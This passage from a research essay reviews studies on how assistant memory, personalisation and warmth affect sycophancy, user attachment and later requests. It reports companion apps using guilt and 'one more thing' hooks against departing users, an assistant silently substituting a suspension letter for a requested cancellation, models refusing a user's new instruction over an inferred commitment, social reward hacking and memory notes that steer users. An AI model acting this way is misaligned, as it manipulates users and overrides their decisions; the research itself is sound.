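Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data for research. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save", and ChatGPT created the rest unasked. A judge model rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

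Suppose this user wanted the bands for a friend's birthday playlist. *HabitusMem* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, points out that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about one's own taste. But the note doesn't mention the friend. A week later the user asks for something to play while cooking, and the assistant offers 1990s guitar bands. He has no strong view and accepts. *Dynamic Long Short-Term Memory Based Memory Storage For Long Horizon LLM Interaction* (2025) lists positive responses to a model's answers among the signs a system can use to learn preferences, so his acceptance counts as evidence. The profile now records that he enjoys grunge, the home page suggests a guide to the Seattle music scene, and he clicks. The profile's three pieces of evidence are not independent, because the first led the assistant to prompt the other two.

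He never told the assistant to favour guitar bands, but the note works like a standing instruction to do so. Such notes can be useful when the user does mean to give an instruction. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a programmer's correction into a lasting rule for a coding agent, so the programmer doesn't have to repeat it. The system limits the rule to the situations it fits and revises it after later feedback.

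*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called PASB to measure what happens when an agent saves a doubtful claim as a note. The researchers tested sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which keep user profiles, general memories and "skills" (written procedures for later tasks). In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user made a claim during a first chat of five messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, and the agent answered three questions in a new chat, with only its own notes carried over from the first.

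In one task, the user says that people should catalogue their belongings and never discard any, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes this preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

Across all the tasks, later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time when it had not. The second figure is well above zero because the new question alone may lead a model to agree with the claim. Agents choose what to save, so some of the gap could arise because they save claims they would have accepted anyway. But when Mao and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points.

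In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user gave it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact about the user. In 25.0%, the note omitted that the claim came from the user. Phrasing strongly affected what the agents saved. OpenClaw saved 7% of claims that users presented as opinions and 77% of those they presented as procedures. Even when later questions concerned a different field, reliance on the claim rose from 17.8% without a note to 43.4% with one.

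Newer models rely on the claim less than older ones, but a note still increases that reliance. Among the latest models from four developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reliance was 16.8% without a note and 40.8% with one. For their predecessors, the figures were 47.3% and 75.9%.

### Telling users apart

In the experiments with simulated users, models learned to manipulate people whom their notes described as gullible or dependent. Memories of real users contain similar information. Dash and colleagues found psychological details in 52% of the memories they examined, most often wishes and goals. One memory records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Nothing in the study suggests that ChatGPT exploited this, but a model whose training rewarded exploiting dependent users could recognise one from that memory.

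Models respond to personal details even without instructions on how to use them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, placed descriptions of invented people before the prompts of nine models. A judge model compared each personalised reply with a reply to the same prompt without the description. If personal details made no difference, the personalised replies would win about half the comparisons.

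The effect of personalisation depended on the model's role. In debates, where the model acted as the user's peer, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons, and the effect was stronger for users whom the researchers rated as wanting validation. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more accepting of their framing of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons. It was usually warmer, but also more likely to question whether the user had understood the problem. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, personal details made no consistent difference to whether the models accepted their framing.

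Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details strengthen whatever behavior the assistant's role calls for. An adviser uses them to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses them to find common ground. That is plausible, but the debates and the requests for advice also differed in subject and wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The descriptions were also invented, not written by a memory system. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an assistant will simply agree more when it knows more about a user.

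### A small bias over many sessions

We can extend the playlist example to show how a bias repeats. Suppose that, without the assistant's influence, the user would ask about rock in half of his music requests. The assistant over-records rock, so rock's share of his profile is always 2 percentage points higher than its share of his actual requests. Some of his requests come from suggestions, which follow the profile, and he writes the rest himself.

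If the profile is based only on requests he composed himself, the bias stays small. Rock makes up 52% of the profile, so even if nine-tenths of his requests come from suggestions, its share of all his requests is only 51.8%. If the profile also counts the suggestions he accepted, each round starts from the result of the one before. With *s* as the share of requests that come from suggestions, the share of rock eventually settles at

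0.5 + 0.02 × *s* / (1 − *s*).

This figure is 52% when half of his requests come from suggestions and 68% when nine-tenths do. The recording error is the same in both cases, and both results can occur even if the model gains nothing from rock.

This calculation assumes that he accepts suggestions in proportion to the profile and never tires of them. Real users get bored, and a user who corrects the profile breaks the loop. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. On average, 47% of a memory's words appeared in the message that triggered it, and the share rose to 84% when they also counted the user's earlier conversations and memories. This increase is only a hint, because a longer text would also match more words by chance.

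A similar loop may operate across a population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how models learn people's opinions from preference data, repeat them to other people and then learn from the results. Memory makes the loop personal and much faster, because a note can affect the next conversation without retraining.

### Agreement with and without memory

Most experiments on memory measure sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as an answer that follows a user's stored belief or preference instead of the evidence the task requires. This definition includes a wrong medical answer based on a user's old misunderstanding, but not vegetarian recipes for a vegetarian.

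In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 38 students in the United States who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for about two weeks, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Forum members had judged the person telling each story to be at fault. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that the researchers had condensed from that history.

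The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
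| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The largest increase, which Jain and colleagues report as 45%, is in percentage points, from 30% of Gemini's replies to roughly 75%. The estimate strictly applies only to the reference group in their regression, users who were neither men nor liberals, but they found no significant differences between groups.

In three of the five models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the full conversations did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information. Even unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, with no details about the user, raised Gemini's agreement rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial assistants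 directly.

In a second test, the students rated how closely political explanations from two of the models matched their own views. Adding the conversation history had no overall effect. But the explanations moved closer to the students' views when the model could infer those views accurately, so the effect here depended on cues about the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared memory systems with plain chat history. Their benchmark, MIST, uses generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, for example that a knee normally bends to 115 degrees at most. A model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject, after seeing either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system made from it. The score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without any context but changes to the user's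 mistaken answer. Averaged over five models, the results were:

| Questions | Chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 6.7% | 11.5% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| Moral choices | 7.9% | 50.6% | 39.3% | 20.6% |

Memory increased sycophancy in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, memory system and subject. The largest relative increase was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral choices, from 1.6% with chat history to 40.2% with Mem0. I give more weight to the smaller effect on science, because a user's values can reasonably influence a moral answer but shouldn't change a factual one, such as how far a knee bends.

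Bensal and colleagues traced most of the harm to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into short notes. The memory systems Mem0 and MemOS draw mainly on what the user wrote, so their notes tend to leave out the assistant's corrections. On moral choices, GPT-5.2 with Mem0 went along with the user's mistake 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported it in the earlier conversation, and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism, because the notes then recorded that the user had changed their mind.

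When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of different lengths, length had no significant effect. The amount of compression therefore wasn't the problem, although the paper blames "lossy compression". Summaries that covered both speakers cut the sycophancy rate on moral choices from 41.0% to 12.8%, even though they were about as short as ordinary notes. Presentation also mattered, as the same chat history produced more sycophancy when the prompt introduced it as memories (21.4%) than when it came with minimal instructions (12.6%).

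*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures. It gave 18 models sets of stored memories along with questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate for sycophancy was about 97%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. On a separate set of questions, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted 53% of the median model's answers.

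These rates don't show how often memory distorts ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that repeatedly altered the memories and questions, favouring combinations that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted the question as a failure if any answer was bad. If each answer independently had a 69% chance of being bad, 97% of questions would count as failures. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so memory did contribute.

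### Does the user change too?

In all these experiments, memory shifts the assistant's answers towards the user's views, whereas steering would change what the user asks for. Agreement could have that effect, since a person who is told that a bad plan is sound may ask for help with it, but it could also leave the user's requests unchanged. The findings can also be explained without assuming that the models were rewarded for influencing users. The researchers added notes to the prompts of models that were already trained, and a model that tends to follow its prompt will follow the notes too.

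*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to showing a change in the user. In its experiment, 360 people managed a fictional investment and wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant. When a major backer withdrew, they decided to pull out too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change, and 45 of them sent it.

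When asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of those 45 people chose suspension and 11 still chose cancellation. Among everyone who got the substituted letter, 70.0% changed their minds, compared with 43.3% of those who got the letter they asked for. The difference suggests that the substitution changed what about a quarter of people said they wanted, although some may have adjusted their answer to fit the letter they had just sent.

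This shows that the assistant influenced its users, but not that memory made the difference. In two other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision before writing anything, but it cited the person's own earlier reasons in only one of them. In that group, 64.5% changed their minds, compared with 56.7% in the other, a difference too small to rule out chance. The assistant also followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show what an assistant would learn from training.

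Researchers have begun to build a reward for using memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their personal memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was instructed to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the personalised answers considerably more often than the users did, so a developer who trained on such judges' ratings would reward more personalisation than people want. The researchers also trained their own reward model, which predicted users' clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy.

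This reward scores one answer at a time. The incentive to influence later requests would be stronger if training covered several sessions and treated writing a note as one of the model's actions. For example, the assistant could record that the shop owner prefers quick fixes to long investigations. If that note made her more likely to receive and accept a suggestion for the easy warning message next month, goal-steering evaluation would reward the assistant for writing the note. The note would be hard to fault because she did once choose a quick fix.

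To test whether memory changes users, a study could randomise individual notes. For each person, the researchers would pick out incidental notes, such as the one about Nirvana, and hide a random half of them from the model. After several weeks, they would count how many of the requests the person wrote without suggestions on the screen concerned the subjects of the active notes, and how many concerned those of the hidden notes. If memory had no effect on what people ask for, the two counts should be about equal. Because each person would have both kinds of note, differences in taste between people could not explain a gap between the counts.

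Such a study would show influence, but not that the model had learned to exert it. To test that, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one rewarded only for the current answer and the other also rewarded for ratings in later sessions. Both copies would then write notes on the same conversations. If the second copy more often recorded preferences that led to easy or highly rated requests, the later ratings would have taught it to steer users' requests through its notes.

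### Holding a user to a long-term aim

Memory can also protect a user from influence, including that of their own passing impulses. An assistant that knows only the current message can't tell that the person asking for an expensive gadget has spent six months saving for a deposit on a flat. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn the architecture. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused and cited the rule, which delighted the programmer.

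Some memory systems try to separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) proposes combining an average of the user's recent behaviour with a slower-moving average that reflects long-term trends, so that one unusual evening affects the profile without overwriting it.

Accurate notes can also improve answers. When the user in the MIST conversations held a correct belief, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer on 38–43% of science questions and 72–87% of moral ones. Plain chat history did about as well on science questions and nearly as well on moral ones, so the benefit came mostly from having the information, in either form. The harm is hard to remove without losing the benefit. In PersistBench, a filter strict enough to cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14% raised the rate of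 failing to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

An assistant that has information about a user's goal may still stop supporting it. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as steady training versus extreme workouts. They had one model defend the goal through ten rounds of objections from a simulated user. The model's responses favored the immediate preference more often in later rounds, and more often still when the objections drew on the user's personal experience.

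An assistant can also hold too firmly to the conclusion of an earlier conversation. Before the experiment with the letters, Yang had six models discuss a past dismissal with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter that contradicted the conversation's conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could still test, including these two, wrote all 130 letters. The conversation had become a reason to resist the user's new instruction, as it would under goal-preserving evaluation.

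The programmer had set the rule and wanted the assistant to enforce it, whereas the models had only inferred the executive's commitment from a conversation. Yang argues that an inferred commitment may justify asking a question but should not override a new instruction. To apply that principle months later, an assistant would need to know whether the user set a stored rule or the assistant inferred it. The notes lacked this information in a quarter of the runs by Mao and colleagues.

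## Do long relationships with an assistant change what people ask of it?

People's requests to an assistant change over several months, even if the assistant does nothing to cause this. Someone looking for work may start by typing "write me a cover letter". Three months later, she pastes in the job advertisement, her last letter and an employer's comments, and asks which of her claims looks weakest. Her requests have changed for good reasons. She has learned what the assistant can do and what information it needs, and she has stopped asking about salaries because its figures were wrong twice.

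Suppose she has also begun to ask which jobs to apply for, a decision she used to make herself. She may have found the advice sound, or got into the habit of asking, or the assistant may have praised her whenever she deferred to it. Her message would read the same in each case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare her with similar people who used a different assistant for the three months.

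A 14-day deployment of PAIR, an agent that offers emotional support, recorded several changes in how people used it, though without a comparison group. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants used it about as often throughout, but their opening account in each session became 3.4% shorter each day, and what they typed per turn became 4.3% shorter. Over two weeks, those declines add up to more than a third and more than two-fifths, respectively. A second paper on the agent, *PAIR* (2026), gives some reasons from interviews. One person had learned to use as few words as possible and increasingly sought practical suggestions. Another had learned to state emotions explicitly, while a third shared less because the advice had become repetitive. Messages could therefore have become shorter because people had learned to use the agent more efficiently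 or because it had disappointed them.

### Liking and wanting

A relationship with an assistant could also change what a person asks for by making them attached to it. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern.

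To steer the behavior of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cool and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of the pattern, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

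On scales from 0 to 100, the warm versions compared with the cool ones as follows:

| Measure | Warm versions minus cool versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | no reliable difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. The feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. After a month, the warm versions had produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

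The reliance score is the closest measure of what people ask for later. It combines whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. The topic affected this score more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher overall than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

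Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their own ratings changed. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cool one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The 23% figure is less informative than these comparisons, because noisy ratings would put some people in the group by chance and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. Both problems affect people with warm and cool versions alike, so they can't easily explain the difference between the versions.

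Participants were paid to attend on a schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether attachment makes people return by choice. At the end, they could choose to give up some time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among 1,506 people who had talked with the model only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

### Social reward hacking

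The timing of these ratings matters for training, because developers often collect preferences from single conversations. A developer who compared the models after one conversation would see an 11-point lead for warmth, but only a 4-point lead after the twentieth. Rewarding return visits might favor warmth more than ratings from the twentieth conversation would, if people come back because they want to rather than because they enjoy it.

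In an earlier paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk and others apply the problem of users' changing standards to relationships, which can alter both what a person wants and how they perceive the result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes social reward hacking as an AI exploiting social cues to raise its ratings, for example by flattering or mirroring the user.

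The relationship affects both the user's next instruction, g₂, and the score the user gives the assistant for carrying it out. Suppose someone who once asked an assistant for recipes becomes fond of it and starts asking for company. She may also rate its recipes more generously. Goal-steering evaluation would then reward the assistant twice for making her fond of it, because her new request is easier to fulfil and her ratings are higher.

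The trial supports part of this argument, since warmth raised ratings and changed what people said they wanted. But the researchers set the warmth themselves, so no model learned it from those ratings. Commercial models have also been getting warmer, for whatever reason. Kirk and colleagues had a model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by about one point per release year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with the pattern at 0.28 of full strength. Attachment in the trial peaked at about 0.5, and warmth at full strength put people off.

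### Heavy users and the people who become them

Phang and colleagues studied emotional use of ChatGPT by running automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support. They also surveyed 4,076 users and spent three months following about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

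Several of the classifiers analyze what users write, including whether they seek support, so this method can track requests for support over time. It can't establish why those requests become more common. A person may ask ChatGPT for comfort more often because of their relationship with it, or because they are going through a divorce.

The second part was a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. According to the revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently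 worse on them, whichever condition they were in.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the researchers randomised the conditions but not the amount of use, so the link between heavy use and harm doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%). Heavy users would be more than four times as likely to be lonely even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

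The platform data has the same problem. In an early sample, most of the classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But people who want company may choose to talk aloud, so the gap doesn't show that using voice makes people want company.

Following people over time helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out lasting differences between people as an explanation. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of companion-chatbot users, 439 people answered a follow-up survey. More intensive use at the start was associated with nearly double the odds of still using the chatbot at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). Using it for companionship, or confiding in it more, did not significantly predict continued use. People who kept using it tended to have lower wellbeing, but a lasting difference such as having few friends nearby could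 produce both the steady use and the low wellbeing.

### How much do personal details add?

A long relationship gives an assistant more information about the user, which might make it more influential. Trials that isolate this factor have mostly found small effects or none. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, even though they noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 for people whose model did not. Memory did make people see the AI as slightly less like a tool and more like a friend, by 3 points.

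Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who talked with a model about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third. Closeness to the AI and its perceived usefulness rose at similar rates in all three groups, so repeated contact appeared to matter more than what the model knew. The study had no group without AI, so some of the change might have come from taking part in any daily study.

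In exploratory analyses, personal disclosures in people's messages increased from day to day in every group, and increased faster with memory. Averaged over the sessions, people with memory made 3.34 disclosures and people without personalisation made 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In a final task, everyone got suggestions from the AI for unusual uses of a household object. People whose model had memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but no more impossible ones. Both exploratory effects are small, and because the study tested so many outcomes, one or both could be due to chance.

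These disclosures are part of what users tell an assistant when they ask for help, so they are a closer measure of changed requests than ratings are. But the researchers chose each day's topic, so the study didn't test whether participants would have brought different problems to the AI.

Personalisation also had a modest effect in much larger experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 issues. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and different prompting by up to 27%, while personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Other research has found larger effects of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages ChatGPT tailored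 to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones.

These experiments measure opinions, which may or may not affect later requests. They also suggest that an assistant can influence people without knowing them well. Training that makes a model more persuasive to everyone could matter more than a long memory, although stored profiles can make some models more likely to agree with their users.

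### When the user says goodbye

An assistant's influence on a user's next message is easiest to see when the user didn't intend to send one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when users say they are leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, each reply following a short conversation and a farewell. In the abstract they call these farewells real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the researchers supplied the goodbyes.

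Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had none. Chai's low figure is a warning against inferring a reward from behaviour, because Chai is the company that had publicly described choosing replies for their predicted engagement. (That account dates from 2023, and its methods may have changed.)

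The researchers tested whether such replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 American adults talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. In the control group, the chatbot said goodbye politely, and people sent 0.23 further messages on average and left within 16 seconds. When it said it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Guilt and coercive language also kept people longer, but the effect was smaller.

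The main measures were time, messages and words, but the researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each tactic. Everyone in the "one more thing" sample showed curiosity, often by asking the chatbot what it was going to say. The chatbot's reply had prompted a new request from people who had finished with the conversation. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra engagement in this group. The teasers that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT's replies could have had the same effect.

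The "one more thing" hook worked without a long relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Both conversations were short, so this doesn't rule out that guilt, for example, has a stronger effect after a year. When 1,137 other people read one of the farewells, the coercive and needy replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hook did not. A company that watched for complaints and cancellations would therefore have had little reason to remove the hook, which was the most effective tactic.

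The experimenters gave the chatbot these lines. The results show that such replies influence users, and that rewarding a chatbot for getting further messages would favour such replies. They do not show that any of the apps learned the replies from such a reward.

### Users who hand over decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious change in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

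Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In some of the severe cases, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, apparently sent Claude's text nearly word for word, and came back for the next message. Within a conversation, users who handed over decisions usually returned for help at each step without delegating more and more. But most conversations that distorted beliefs escalated, with users building on each confirmation and asking for the next.

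Anthropic emphasises that these users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, which Claude supplied. That is a fair objection to describing the whole pattern as manipulation. However, the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. They found requests and signs of reliance, but could not tell whether Claude's earlier answers had led users to make these requests, or how requests and reliance change over a relationship.

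Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. Part of that drop is due to the method, which counted expressions of regret among the signs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Asking for ratings after users have seen the consequences may therefore correct the ratings when an assistant helped with a badly judged message to an ex-partner, but not when it supported a conspiracy theory the user still believes.

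These figures suggest that training directly on thumbs-up ratings could reward an assistant for taking over decisions, but they don't establish it, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more restrained answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, by using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of such replies. On those prompts, at least, the preference model did not show the bias found in the raw ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

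Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in how people use Claude or in who leaves ratings. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer of the ratings are complaints about mistakes, which raises the share of every other kind of feedback.

### From attachment to a changed instruction

For a relationship to change a user's instructions, repeated contact has to change something in the user, and that change has to show up in what the user asks for. Researchers have measured parts of this sequence, mostly in different people and over different periods:

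| Link | Evidence | Did researchers assign people at random? |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer assistant increases attachment and the stated wish for AI company | Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Yes |
| An assistant with memory hears more about its user | Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Yes, but the effect is small and uncertain |
| A hook at the end of a chat prompts another message | De Freitas and colleagues, one conversation | Yes |
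| Intensive use leads to continued use | *Living with AI Companions*, two surveys | No |
| Experience changes how people word requests and what help they seek | *PAIR*, two weeks | No |

The best evidence that people change their requests comes from the shortest relationship, while the best evidence about a month of contact concerns feelings and intentions. Combining these findings would be risky, because a person may feel sad when the conversations end but go on asking the assistant for the same things, or may hand over every decision without feeling attached to it.

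None of these studies randomly assigned people to different assistants for months, let them ask for whatever they liked, and compared their requests. The trial by Kirk and colleagues came close in one respect, because participants chose what to discuss from a menu of 25 topics within their assigned subject. If people with the warm versions moved towards more personal topics over the four weeks while people with the cool versions did not, that would be evidence that a relationship had changed what people chose to discuss with the assistant.

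## How could a developer tell steering from help?

A good adviser also changes what people ask for. A client who sees an accountant about a tax form may leave asking about a pension, and be better off for it. If the shop owner's assistant persuades her to settle for a warning message, her next request will read the same whether the assistant was saving her a week of pointless searching or avoiding a task it would probably fail.

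Steering and help can also coincide when the reward and the user's interests favour the same request. A developer then can't tell them apart, but has little reason to worry. Cases where the reward and the user's interests favour different requests are the informative ones.

### Four marks of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

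Developers can use training records, but not conversation logs, to tell whether training gave a model an incentive to influence people. The records show which user reactions counted as success, over what period, and which kinds of request brought the model the most reward. Checking the training objective alone is not enough to rule out manipulation, because a model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training texts.

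A machine's behaviour is intentional if some reasoning or planning about an objective produces it, making it a systematic pattern rather than an accident. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues consider it promising to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. For example, a developer could retrain the shop owner's assistant so that finding faults and writing warnings score equally well, then see whether its behaviour changes. Ordinary logs can't show whether the assistant would adapt, because they only record what it did under the original consequences.

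Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Logs can show part of it. In the booking experiments with simulated users, for example, the logs contained an error that the assistant never mentioned. But logs don't show what a user understood. Asking users is also unreliable, because they may misjudge how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

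Under one definition that the 2023 paper discusses, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires comparing how she fared with how she would have fared without the action, and logs don't record the latter.

Logs are best at recording changes in behaviour, but a change in behaviour is not one of the four marks, and it can have more than one explanation. The 2026 study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already settling in for a long conversation may have been more likely to bring up romance.

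### Recording who wrote each instruction

A developer can at least log where requests and memories come from. The product could label each request as typed, accepted from a suggestion, edited from a suggestion or generated by a scheduled task. It could label each memory as dictated by the user or inferred by the model, and keep the source message. It should also record suggestions that the user saw and ignored, because in the autocomplete experiments opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggested words. For the freelance web developer, these logs would have shown that she wrote only one of the week's requests herself.

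However, users also type ideas they got from the assistant, so authorship is not the same as influence. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to trace both in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to break a goal, such as a day's itinerary in Manhattan, into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then links each requirement to the message that introduced it and to any earlier messages that may have prompted it.

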